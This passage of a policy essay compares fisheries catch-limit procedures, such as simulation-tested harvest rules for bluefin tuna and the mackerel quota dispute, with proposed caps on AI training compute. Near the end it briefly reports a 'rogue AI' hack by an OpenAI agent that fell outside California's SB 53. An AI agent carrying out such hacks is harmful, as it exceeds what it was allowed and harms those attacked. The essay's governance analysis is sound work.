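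Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit even on its own, because some delay is better than none. Their larger concern is that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once when it was lifted. If achievable loss kept falling at the pace since early 2026, a one-year halt could leave a gap of up to 0.156 between the limit and the loss companies could reach. At OpenAI's earlier, slower rate, loss would take about seven years to fall that far. The ICES rule allows the advised catch to rise by at most 20% at a time. A regulator relaxing a loss limit would need a similar restriction, with new safety tests before each step.

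## Testing the whole procedure by simulation

A catch limit depends on survey data, a model, a control rule, a buffer and often a stability constraint. Parts that look sensible alone can still do harm in combination. For example, the stability constraint on Northeast Arctic cod kept limits high while assessments were overestimating the stock. Management strategy evaluation (MSE) tests the parts together by simulating decades of fishing under a proposed procedure before managers adopt it. Most of the fisheries simulations described so far, including those of Gulf of Maine cod, used some form of MSE.

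### One simulated year at a time

Managers first state their goals in numbers, such as how often a stock should be above Bmsy after thirty years, because a computer can count that but can't test for "a healthy stock".

Scientists then build several operating models, which are simulated fish populations that fit the past data and could plausibly resemble the real one. The models differ in whatever scientists are unsure about, such as natural mortality or how many young fish a small stock produces.

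In each simulated year, the computer generates survey data from the operating model and adds realistic errors. It estimates the stock from those data, applies the proposed rule, and removes the resulting catch from the simulated population. The next table shows the invented stock over two years under a 20% harvest rate, with random survey errors and boats landing 5% more than the limit.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
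|---|---|---|
| True biomass (tonnes) | 80,000 | 79,040 |
| Estimate | 96,000 (20% too high) | 71,136 (10% too low) |
| Limit at 20% of the estimate | 19,200 | 14,227 |
| Catch | 20,160 | 14,939 |
| Surplus from growth and births | 19,200 | 19,121 |
| True biomass a year later | 79,040 | 83,222 |

The harvest control rule uses only the estimate, as it would in reality, but scientists can judge it by the simulated stock's true biomass. The computer repeats the cycle over simulated decades, then starts again with new random errors, often hundreds of times for each operating model.

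Repeating the cycle matters because each catch changes the stock that the next survey samples. In their yellowfin tuna example, Kell, De Bruyn and Mosqueira compared a full MSE with an ordinary projection, in which only the number of young fish varied. The MSE results were noticeably more variable, even when the simulated assessment used the right model. When the number of young fish fell permanently, managers at first set limits too high because they still overestimated the stock's productivity. The stock and the fishing pressure also oscillated under the rule with a biomass trigger, because the assessment took a few years to detect each recovery.

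### Choosing a rule without agreeing on the stock

Suppose scientists can't tell whether a stock is the fast-growing or the slow-growing version from the earlier fitting example. Each version can serve as an operating model. With accurate estimates and no random variation, three constant harvest rates lead to these long-run results:

| Harvest rate | Fast-growing: biomass (tonnes) | Fast-growing: yearly catch | Slow-growing: biomass (tonnes) | Slow-growing: yearly catch |
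|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 175,000 | 8,750 | 125,000 | 6,250 |
| 8% | 160,000 | 12,800 | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| 20% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

Two scientists who disagree about the stock can still agree that a 20% harvest rate is too dangerous, because it destroys the stock in one of the two versions. A 5% rate is safe in both, but it gives up 11,250 tonnes a year if the stock is the fast-growing one. A rule that starts at 5% and raises the rate when the survey index rises might recover much of that catch. Managers can test this by simulating the whole cycle under both versions.

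The scientists still have to agree on which versions are plausible and how much weight to give each. That is usually easier than agreeing on a single estimate, but the same dispute can return later.

### The whaling competition

The method comes from the International Whaling Commission. In the 1970s the commission set catch limits with a formula that required estimates of each whale stock's size and productivity. Its scientists often couldn't agree on those estimates, so the formula was of little help. In 1982 the commission voted to halt commercial whaling, and its scientific committee began looking for a rule that would work despite the disagreements.

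Five teams proposed competing procedures. The committee tested them in hundred-year simulations of whale populations, including cases with biased abundance estimates and false catch records. It recommended one in 1991, and the commission accepted it in 1994. The chosen procedure uses only past catches and abundance estimates with their errors. The commission has never used it to set a commercial catch limit, because the halt is still in force.

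Doug Butterworth, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, was on one of the five teams. Three decades later he and Rebecca Rademeyer designed the rule that now sets catch limits for Atlantic bluefin tuna.

### The bluefin procedure

ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, sets one catch limit for bluefin in the western Atlantic and another for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. Each area has its own stock, but ICCAT notes that the fish travel long distances and mix, so boats in one area also catch fish from the other stock. Poor data made it hard for scientists to give firm advice, and governments often struggled to agree on limits.

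The scientists built 48 operating models and ran each one 48 times for every candidate rule, which gave 2,304 simulated histories of thirty years. ICCAT lists four candidates from different teams. The commission wanted a rule that met these objectives:

- Status: at least a 60% chance that each stock is healthy in year 30, meaning that it is neither overfished nor under too much fishing pressure.
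- Safety: at most a 15% chance that either stock falls below 40% of Bmsy at any time in years 11 to 30.
- Yield: the largest possible catches in both areas.
- Stability: the limits on change described earlier, 20% up and 35% down.

The safety objective leaves out the first ten years because some operating models start with a depleted stock, which no rule could rebuild at once. That is reasonable, but a rule could then meet the objective even if a stock crashed and recovered within those ten years.

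The commission chose the Butterworth and Rademeyer rule, known as BR, which doesn't use an assessment model. For each area, it scales five abundance indices so that each averages 1 over a past period, then combines them into a weighted average that gives less weight to the noisier ones. It averages the result over three years to get a number, J. The catch limit is proportional to J when J is at least 1, and to J² when it is lower. If J falls from 1 to 0.8, the formula cuts the catch limit to 64% of its former level, before the smoothing and stability constraints apply.

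The designers tuned the rule's constants until the simulated stocks met the 60% objective. They also tripled the weight of three western indices to avoid a steep drop in the typical simulated catch limit in the 2030s. Such choices are legitimate in an MSE, which judges a rule by its outcomes. But they make the rule depend heavily on its operating models, and if those models are wrong, the extra weight is no longer justified.

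ICCAT (2022) announced the rule's first limits, 2,726 tonnes in the west and 40,570 in the east, for 2023 to 2025.

### Exceptional circumstances

Procedures of this kind usually include a clause for exceptional circumstances. Scientists check every year whether conditions have moved outside what the simulations covered. If so, managers may suspend or modify the rule.

Scientists have run this check for southern bluefin tuna, a different species with its own commission. Takahashi and Itoh (2025), in *A check of operating model predictions*, compared new data with the ranges that operating models from 2019 had predicted. The data were Japanese catch rates, an estimate of two-year-old fish from genetic tagging, and counts of closely related fish. All were within range, so the rule could continue. The catch rate for 2025 was then so high that scientists advised the commission to consider it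 an exceptional circumstance. According to CCSBT, the commission noted this advice but still adopted the limit that the procedure gave for 2027 to 2029, so declaring exceptional circumstances doesn't have to stop a rule.

For Atlantic bluefin, the difficulty was a new genetic estimate of the western stock. Scientists compare DNA from adults and young fish to match parents with their offspring. Suppose they sample 1,000 adults and 1,000 young fish. Each young fish has two parents, so there are 2,000 parental links. If 50 of those links lead to sampled adults, the sample contains about 2.5% of the adults, so there are about 40,000 adults in total. This estimate doesn't depend on how easily boats catch fish.

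ICCAT's 2025 scientific advice, *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*, calls the result a breakthrough. When scientists added it to the operating models, the median estimate of the western stock in 2016 rose from about 0.7 to 1.0 times Bmsy. They couldn't agree on whether this was an exceptional circumstance, and ICCAT (2025) summarised both positions for the member governments. The clause requires the stock to be in a state "not previously considered to be plausible", and one group argued that it wasn't, because the new biomass estimate was within the range already tested. The other replied that the estimate had changed scientists' understanding of the stock and affected how well the rule met its objectives.

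The scientists therefore offered two sets of limits, one from the adopted rule and one from a version retuned to the new evidence:

| | West (tonnes) | East (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for 2023–2025 | 2,726 | 40,570 |
| Adopted rule | 2,568 | 48,403 |
| Retuned rule | 2,963 | 45,191 |
| Limit set for 2026–2028 | 3,081.6 | 48,403 |

The original rule was supposed to apply unless scientists confirmed exceptional circumstances. Governments followed it in the east, where it gave the higher figure. In the west, ICCAT (2025) set a limit exactly 20% above the rule's output and 4% above the retuned version's. It noted that the protocol does not treat catches up to 120% of the rule's limit as exceptional. Governments thus used a tolerance for catches to justify a higher limit. In a press release, ICCAT (2025) said both limits followed the current procedure, but this is only loosely true of the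 western one.

That decision left no margin for extra catches, and a dispute over them began within weeks. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would no longer count its recreational catch towards its quota. ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches* (2026) includes objections from Canada, the European Union and Japan. Canada argued that the change would invalidate all the test results, because the simulations assumed that the limit covered all fish killed by fishing. Japan put the 2024 American recreational catch at 451 tonnes. If American anglers caught that much again and every country filled its quota, the total catch would be about 3,530 tonnes, 38% above the rule's original output.

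The wording of the clause caused part of the trouble. The 48 operating models covered such a wide range that the new biomass estimate fell inside it, yet the evidence moved the western limit by 15%. A better test would be to rerun the simulations with the new evidence and suspend the rule if it no longer met its objectives. Governments would also need to agree on what happens when scientists can't decide.

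### Costs, and what nobody thought of

In February 2025, before the bluefin dispute, ICCAT's scientists discussed an outside review of five of their MSE processes. ICCAT's *Report of the Working Group on Stock Assessment Methods (WGSAM) Meeting* (2025) describes a heavy workload, with eight processes under way. The reviewers advised running no more than two at once, each for about two years. The whaling commission already works this way, and the Mediterranean fisheries commission completes one process a year.

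The work was delayed mainly because scientists kept adding new data while they were building the models. The reviewers recommended a cut-off date, after which scientists would hold new evidence for the next scheduled review. The working group also asked for a permanent coordinator, who would cost about €170,000 in 2026. Even an adopted rule needs maintenance. The procedure for North Atlantic albacore includes a stock model whose software is no longer supported, so scientists are testing a replacement.

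Negotiating a procedure also takes time. Pacific bluefin had fallen to 2.6% of its historic population before it began to recover. WCPFC, the fisheries commission for the western and central Pacific, records that scientists tested sixteen candidate rules for it. De Augustinis (2026) reports in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help* that the eastern Pacific commission adopted a procedure in September after ten years of research and mediation. At the same meeting, the commission failed to agree on rules for three other tuna species. Ligaiula (2026) reports in *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna* that the western commission has since adopted the same procedure, which both commissions will use from January 2027.

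Butterworth himself criticised ICCAT's measure of success, arguing that the "healthy" category restricts fishing pressure even when a stock is large, which reduces catch without making the stock safer. He also preferred medians to small probabilities, because simulations estimate the extremes of a distribution poorly. The working group agreed with him about the extremes but kept the measure, partly because ICCAT's principles require it to avoid overfishing. The group also warned that any change to the operating models might invalidate a rule tuned to an exact target. The bluefin rule was tuned to exactly 60%, and the genetic estimate changed its operating models later that year.

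An MSE's most serious weakness is that it can only cover dangers that somebody thought to include. ICCAT's working group acknowledged that it isn't always clear how large a climate effect to simulate. The tropical tuna models deliberately leave out biological interactions between the three species. ICES twice judged the rule for Northeast Arctic cod precautionary before it led to overfishing. Simulation therefore provides strong evidence against the rules that fail and weaker evidence for the one that passes.

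### A small test for a training cap

The same method can test a rule for a training cap. In this hypothetical test, a regulator wants to keep effective compute at or below 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. Its best guess is that the efficiency multiplier, A, grows 6-fold a year, and each year it sets a cap meant to be correct at the end of that year.

The operating models are three possible truths about A. It might grow 20-fold every year, 3-fold every year, or alternate between the two, starting with 20-fold. The regulator considers three rules:

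- Forecast only: always assume 6-fold growth, and never measure A again.
- Yearly measurement: learn the true A at the end of each year, then assume 6-fold growth for the next.
- Repeat last year: learn the true A, then assume that next year's growth will match last year's.

The table shows permitted effective compute at the end of years one, two and three, as a multiple of the intended limit. A value below 1 means the cap was too strict.

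| Rule | 20-fold every year | 3-fold every year | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 3.3, 11, 37 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 3.3, 1.7, 5.6 |
| Yearly measurement | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.3, 0.5, 3.3 |
| Repeat last year | 3.3, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 3.3, 0.15, 6.7 |

Without measurement, the error compounds, and after three years the cap is 37 times too loose or eight times too strict. Measuring every year keeps the cap at 3.3 times too loose or two times too strict, even though the regulator never improves the 6-fold guess. Over several years, feedback matters more than a good forecast.

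Assuming that last year's growth will repeat is the best rule if progress is steady and the worst if it is erratic. In the alternating case, the regulator expects 20-fold growth just before a slow year and 3-fold growth just before a fast one. A regulator unsure how steady progress will be might prefer yearly measurement, which never overshoots by more than 3.3 times in this test.

### What a full test would add

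These results depend on perfect measurements, and a full test would add noise. Suppose each measurement of A can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. At 20-fold growth, the overshoot under yearly measurement would then range from 2.2 to 5. Noise would affect the third rule more, because the rule calculates growth from two measurements and applies it to the later one, so an error in the later one counts twice. If the later measurement were too low and the earlier one too high, the cap could be 3.4 times too high, even with steady progress.

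Measuring A and updating the cap quickly matters more than measuring A precisely, at least within the range of errors assumed here. If the regulator learns A a year late, the cap has to rely on two years of forecast growth, and the overshoot at 20-fold growth settles at 11 instead of 3.3. With prompt measurements and a new cap every quarter, the overshoot would be about 1.35.

Evasion can defeat the feedback altogether. Suppose companies conceal their best methods, so that the regulator measures 10-fold growth when actual growth is 20-fold. Under yearly measurement, the overshoot would be 3.3 in the first year, 6.7 in the second and 13 in the third. The error accumulates again because the regulator never measures the hidden part of A. A test should also include companies that exceed the cap, just as a fisheries simulation should include catches above the limit.

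The cap would also affect the growth of A. If companies can't train large models, they may find fewer improvements, which would slow growth, or they may put the spare money and staff into efficiency, which would speed it up. With yearly measurement and the same 6-fold guess, the yearly overshoot would fall to 1.7 if growth slowed from 20-fold to 10-fold, and rise to 6.7 if it sped up to 40-fold. Nobody has evidence from a binding cap to show which is more likely, so the operating models should include both.

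A regulator would need to set objectives before running any of this. One might be to keep the chance that permitted effective compute passes 3 × 10^24 FLOP within five years to at most 5%. Another might be to allow as much training as possible within that risk. The models could use steady growth rates from about 2-fold to 60-fold, taken from the published estimates, and some should include a sudden jump, like the one that came with the first reasoning models. A simulation this simple runs in seconds, so the main work is agreeing on what to include. Ten years of negotiation would be far too long, and even the two years that ICCAT's reviewers recommended would be slow. The regulator could start with a cautious interim rule and replace it once the tests were finished.

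The rule would need its own clause for exceptional circumstances. The clause should apply if measured growth falls outside the tested range, or if the rule fails its objectives when the regulator reruns the test with new evidence. If reviewers can't agree whether the clause applies, the law should impose the lower of the competing caps, since governments may choose the higher one if they are free to, as ICCAT's members did.

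## Making the scientific limit binding

A tested rule protects a stock only if managers have to follow it and boats have to stop at the limit. The United States requires both by law. In the European Union, scientists recommend a limit, but ministers may set a higher one. When several countries fish the same stock, no higher authority can impose a limit on all of them.

### A ceiling that managers cannot raise

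Before 2006, US regional councils could set catch limits above the level their scientists recommended. Congress ended this when it reauthorised the Magnuson-Stevens Act that year. A council's annual catch limit may not exceed the acceptable biological catch (ABC) that its scientific committee recommends, but it may be lower. Fishers and conservation groups can challenge the limits in federal court. The requirement has exceptions for some very short-lived species and for some stocks under international agreements.

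For most groundfish stocks in the Gulf of Alaska, federal managers set the total allowable catch (TAC) equal to the ABC (Federal Register, 2026). For pollock, the State of Alaska gives its own fishery 2.5% of the ABC, or 3,326 tonnes, and federal managers set their limit low enough to keep the combined catch within the ABC. In October 2025 the state raised its share of Pacific cod in one area from 30% to 35%, and federal managers reduced their limit so that the combined limit stayed the same.

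Managers can still set a catch limit below a binding ceiling. In the Bering Sea, a separate cap of 2 million tonnes on all groundfish often keeps the pollock limit well below its ABC. The regression in *An evaluation of ABC and TAC projections for the Bering Sea* implies that when the pollock ABC rises by 10%, the limit rises by only about 3.5%.

### What happens after an overrun

The 2006 amendments also require accountability measures, which are steps to prevent an overrun or make up for one. During the season, managers can reduce how much each boat may land per trip, or close the fishery as landings approach the limit. After an overrun, they can shorten the next season or subtract the excess from the next limit. For a stock under a rebuilding plan, federal guidelines call for subtracting the full excess unless scientific evidence supports a smaller deduction. If catches exceed a stock's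 limit more than once in four years, the council should re-evaluate its limits and accountability measures.

Managers can also aim for a catch below the limit, called the annual catch target, to allow for errors in controlling the boats. Suppose the invented stock has a limit of 13,000 tonnes, and catches vary around the target with a sigma of 0.1. To keep the chance of an overrun at 10%, managers would set the target at 13,000 × exp(−1.28 × 0.1), or about 11,400 tonnes, using the same formula as for P*. If the yearly errors are independent, the chance of two or more overruns in four years is then 5%, compared with 69% if managers aimed for the limit itself.

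Managers sometimes adopt such a target only after a lawsuit. Recreational anglers in the Gulf of Mexico repeatedly exceeded their quota for red snapper, and commercial fishermen sued the federal fisheries agency. In 2014 a federal court ruled that the agency had failed to hold the anglers to their limit. Managers then set the anglers' target 20% below the limit and cut that year's federal season to nine days.

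### Limits that ministers may raise

EU law requires ministers to take scientific advice into account when they set fishing limits, but doesn't require them to stay within it. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Landing the blame*, found that ministers set about seven in ten limits above the advice between 2001 and 2015, on average by about 20%. The EU has since banned most discarding, which changed what the limits cover, so more recent limits are hard to compare with those.

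The EU is stricter with countries that exceed a catch limit than with ministers who set the limit too high. If a member state exceeds its quota by 30%, the Commission subtracts 1.4 times the excess from a later quota.

### The mackerel dispute

Northeast Atlantic mackerel cross the waters of the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. In the 2000s the fish spread north-west, and Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 159,263 in 2011, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). Countries with a long history of fishing mackerel wanted shares based on past catches, while the newcomers argued that shares should reflect where the fish now were.

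The six have sometimes agreed on the total. In October 2024 they accepted the ICES figure of 576,958 tonnes for 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. But without a full agreement on shares, governments declared quotas that added up to 760,714 tonnes.

| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
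| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,199,103 | 1,082,656 | 27% |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (forecast) | 31% |

The fleets stayed within the combined quotas every year, so policing the boats better would not have solved the problem. ICES puts the average excess over its advice since 2010 at 39%.

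ICES cut its advised catch for 2026 by 70%, to 174,357 tonnes, because the spawning stock had fallen below Blim, the level at which it may produce too few young. Ireland's seafood development agency, BIM, estimated in *ICES advice* that following the advice would cut the Irish quota from 39,914 tonnes to 10,907 and cost about €48 million.

This time the scientists disagreed too. The usual ICES formula gave a catch of 299,010 tonnes, which had to be reduced if it would leave the stock below Blim. That depended on how many young fish were expected to join the stock. The expert group based its forecast on the years since 2014, which required no reduction. The group that drafts the advice used only the years since 2017, when fewer young fish had joined, and arrived at a lower figure. The Pelagic Advisory Council (2026), which represents the fishing industry and other interest groups in the EU,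 accepted the final figure but objected that the drafters had overruled the experts.

In ICES's forecast, the choice made little immediate difference to the stock. The chance that it would still be below Blim in 2027 was 57% with the higher catch, 50% with the lower one, and 39% even with no fishing in 2026.

In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands adopted the higher figure as the total catch limit. Their agreement, which the Scottish Government published, gave them 79.45% of that total and left 20.55% for everyone else. Each party may exceed its quota by up to 10%, and the excess comes off its quota the following year. The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) counts the deal as a reduction in fishing pressure of 9.23% of the total.

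EU ministers at first followed the science and set provisional limits 70% lower for the first half of 2026, according to WeAreAquaculture's *European fisheries ministers strike deal on 2026 catch limits*. An article in EU Reporter criticised the four-party total for being 72% above the advice, but the EU adopted the same total when talks failed. The European Commission (2026) explained in a letter to the Pelagic Advisory Council that ministers wanted to ensure "a level playing field" for EU fleets. The Commission put the coastal states' combined quotas at about 108% of the total.

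Russia, which fishes mackerel mainly in international waters, set itself a quota of another 67,548 tonnes. This brought the combined quotas to about 390,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES advised. If the EU and Greenland had applied the same percentages to the ICES figure, they would have given up about 36,000 tonnes, and the combined quotas would still have been twice the advice. The EU's decision is therefore understandable, but the scientific limit has no effect if every government reasons this way.

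The other members of NEAFC, the fisheries commission for the area's international waters, have tried to restrain Russia by refusing services to its boats. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports that they limited Russia's catch there to 1,495 tonnes, 0.5% of the four-party total. If Russian boats exceed the limit, members may not refuel them or take fish from them at sea, and the EU, the UK and Iceland also bar them from their ports. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that the measures took effect on 28 August despite Russia's objection. The European Commission considers them insufficient, partly because Russian vessels transfer fish at sea more than 100 times a year without proper monitoring.

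Some governments also wanted to change the rule. ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026) describes a June request from the four parties and Greenland to test rules that allow some fishing when the stock is below safe limits. ICES agreed to list any options that proved precautionary, but kept its main advice separate because the request did not come from all the managers involved.

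In September 2026 ICES doubled its catch advice for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes, although the spawning stock estimate had risen by only about 17%, to 3.2 million tonnes. Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, explains in *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) that the stock was now just above the critical limit, which greatly affected the advice.

In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, Strong (2026) reports that Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, argued that the improvement "vindicates" how the coastal states set the 2026 total. The new estimate suggests that ICES's earlier forecast was too low. But ICES had expected a stock of only 2.8 million tonnes in 2026 even without fishing that year, so the 2026 limit can't explain the increase. The advised catch has doubled, but it is still below the 390,000 tonnes that governments had allowed for 2026.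 In *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, Jonassen (2026) reports that the coastal states have struggled to agree on shares and generally still catch well more than advised.

Atlantic yellowfin tuna is a similar case to mackerel. Catches have exceeded the agreed limit for 12 years, and governments again failed to divide it in November 2026 (Bylett, 2026, *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*).

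### Do binding limits lead to recovery?

At the end of 2023, 21 US stocks were on the official overfishing list, the fewest on record, and 47 were on the overfished list, according to National Fisherman's *NOAA's 2023 Status of Stocks highlights successful management*. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* reports that the overfishing list grew slightly in 2024 and the overfished list shrank significantly. One more stock recovered that year, bringing the total since 2000 to 51.

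These lists cover only stocks whose status is known. *By the Numbers*, from the American environmental group NRDC, reports that managers know the overfishing status of 72% of stocks and the overfished status of 52%. A stock can also leave a list because scientists revise an estimate or a reference point, even if the fish population hasn't changed.

Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, found that regions with less-developed management had on average three times the harvest rates and half the fish abundance of intensively managed ones. This is good evidence for management in general but weaker evidence for a legal ceiling, because countries with strict limits usually also have better surveys, richer governments and more control over their fleets. Some had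 also reduced their fleets before the limits became binding.

Causation may also run the other way, because governments can accept binding limits more easily when stocks are healthy and the limits don't require painful cuts. Comparing countries can't separate these explanations. A stronger test would follow similar stocks before and after a change in the law, though other policies and ocean conditions would still change at the same time.

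### Who sets, enforces and bears a training cap

A law on training caps has to state whether the technical body's figure is a ceiling or only advice. The choice matters because the estimates differ so much. EU ministers can depart from scientific advice on catch limits. If governments had the same freedom with training caps, they could assume a first-year efficiency gain of 3-fold instead of 16-fold, making the cap five times looser without openly abandoning the limit. Under the American model, the technical body would choose the estimate, and governments could lower the resulting cap but not raise it. Companies would then have more reason to lobby the technical body, so its members would need fixed terms and strict rules on financial interests.

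Deducting an overrun from next year's catch limit works for fisheries because leaving more fish in the sea can offset the earlier excess. If a company exceeded its training cap, subtracting compute from its next run would leave the oversized model in use. The automatic response should therefore apply to the model itself. For example, the law could forbid the company to release the model or use it internally until inspectors had tested it.

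A regulator can also prevent some overruns by stopping a run before it reaches the cap, much as managers close a fishery early. Dean and Larsen project a 6% error for audited company accounts. If a run's meter could be wrong by that much, the regulator would enforce a cap of 10^23 FLOP by stopping the run at 10^23/1.06, or 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This buffer is small compared with the one for uncertainty about the efficiency multiplier, A.

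Neither measure works on an undetected training run. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. More organisations can break a lower cap, and enforcing it is more expensive.

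A cap on each training run applies the same limit everywhere, so it doesn't require national shares and avoids the quarrel behind the mackerel dispute. However, it restricts companies that can afford larger runs and barely affects those that can't.

A cap on the world's total training compute would again set governments arguing over how to divide it, whether by past use, chips owned, population or something else. If their claims added up to 130% of the total, as the mackerel quotas did in 2026, the world would exceed the cap by 30% even if every company obeyed its government. If algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year, holding total effective compute constant would also mean cutting each country's compute allowance by 83% a year, so governments would probably keep reopening the division. A regulator might still want a total cap, because a limit on each run doesn't restrict how many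 models companies train.

Even with a per-run cap, a government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to loosen its own limit, as the EU did with mackerel. Countries inside an agreement could pressure those outside it by withholding what they need to train models, much as NEAFC's members withhold fuel and port access. Koopmanschap and Barten list two such measures in the MIRI draft: export controls on AI chips and restrictions on cloud access for countries that haven't joined.

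## How fish stocks and training compute differ

Fisheries procedures depend on facts about fish, some of which have no counterpart in AI training. A few of these differences make a training cap easier to run than a catch limit, but most make it harder.

### Fish grow back, but models persist

In the first example, a limit set from an overestimate left the invented stock overfished at 49,000 tonnes. If managers then closed the fishery, the stock would grow back in three years to 100,000 tonnes, the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. Real recoveries can be far slower. Canada kept its main commercial fishery for northern cod closed for 32 years. But recovery is usually possible, and managers rely on it when they adopt rebuilding plans or deduct an overrun from the next limit.

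A training run cannot be reversed in a comparable way. Barnett explains in *The Closing Window* that developers make many copies of a model during ordinary training, spread over many chips. The weights of the best open models (the learned numbers that make up a model) take up only about a terabyte. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so after training, inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters.

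Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Another is continued algorithmic progress, because no one can withdraw a training method once it is widely known.

Rebuilding plans and deductions are therefore of little use for a training cap, and the safety margin matters more. A fish stock can recover after a year of overfishing, but a regulator setting training caps has to worry about whether any cap is ever far too high. Suppose it sets a new cap each quarter for five years at a P* of 0.05. If the twenty errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one cap exceeds the true limit. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a P* of about 0.0026 each quarter. Real errors persist from quarter to quarter, which lowers the total risk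 by an unknown amount. A regulator would do better to state the acceptable risk for the whole period and test the rule against it by simulation, as ICCAT did with its safety objective for bluefin tuna.

### Nobody has seen where danger begins

Fisheries scientists have watched many stocks shrink, so they know roughly how small a stock can get before it produces too few young, but nobody has observed the level of effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. This makes the limit on effective compute, L, uncertain, in addition to the efficiency multiplier, A.

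Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear because the tests mark answers only right or wrong. The article counters that pass-or-fail scoring is often the relevant measure, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or doesn't.

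California has already had trouble with a compute threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack by an OpenAI agent. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

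The four proposals that name a prohibition give some idea of how uncertain L is. Their limits of 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP have a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, which is a sigma of about 3.5 on the natural-log scale. If errors in L and A are independent, they combine as

total sigma = √(sigma of L² + sigma of A²).

With the working sigma of 1.2 for A, the total is 3.7, and halving the sigma for A would reduce the total only to 3.5. The two parts are much closer in size for a fish stock. Privitera-Johnson and Punt's one-year figures of 0.384 for biomass and 0.562 for the overfishing limit (OFL) imply that Fmsy and the other inputs contribute about 0.41.

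Putting 3.7 into the P* formula would be a mistake. At a P* of 0.05, the formula would divide the cap by about 400, a factor derived from four policy documents that partly reflect choices about how much risk to accept. The P* buffer still makes sense for errors in A, but for errors in L the regulator has to rely on the trigger based on test scores. That trigger is therefore more important than its counterpart in a fishery.

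Hooker suggests replacing fixed thresholds with one set each year at a percentile of the models released, and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. The thresholds Hooker criticises are meant to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and a percentile is a reasonable way to do that. It would not work as a prohibition, because the threshold would rise as all models became more capable. The older ICES trend rule had a similar fault because it had no target.

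### One history instead of hundreds of stocks

Ralston and colleagues could estimate sigma from 81 assessments of 17 stocks, and Edgar and colleagues could look for one-sided revisions across 230 stocks. A regulator of AI training has only one history to draw on, which researchers have studied several times using overlapping data.

That history may also contain very few important events. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 on a logarithmic scale. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. If changes of that size arrive at random but at a steady average rate, two in eleven years implies a 17% chance of another in any given year, with a 95% interval from 2% to 48%. An average yearly gain obscures this risk, because most years would fall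 below it and a few far above it.

The lack of repeated cases weakens every procedure that uses a measured error rate. Sigma becomes largely a judgement, and Mohn's rho means little until the regulator has several rounds of its own estimates. Measuring A separately for mathematics, software and biology would produce more figures, but they would be more like three surveys of one stock than surveys of three stocks, because one new training method could move all three at once. Simulation is less affected, because scientists can test a rule against a range of possible futures without knowing how likely each one is.

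### Developers can change what the regulator measures

Fishers respond to limits too, by misreporting catches, discarding fish or moving to other species, but they can't make cod grow faster. AI developers create the growth in A that the regulator is trying to estimate, and a binding cap gives them a reason to put their effort into whatever it doesn't cover, which could be reinforcement learning, computing time spent on each answer, or better data.

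*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute, and that most estimates include only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training text with existing models and 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model on it. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the run is legal if the law counts only the final stage, but almost six times the cap if the law uses the EU's definition. Fisheries have the same problem when a catch limit covers landings but not the fish that crews throw overboard.

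A broad definition of training compute, one that counts training after the first stage, seems practical. backslashN reports McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes this later training. If one company can produce such a total, a law can require all companies to produce one.

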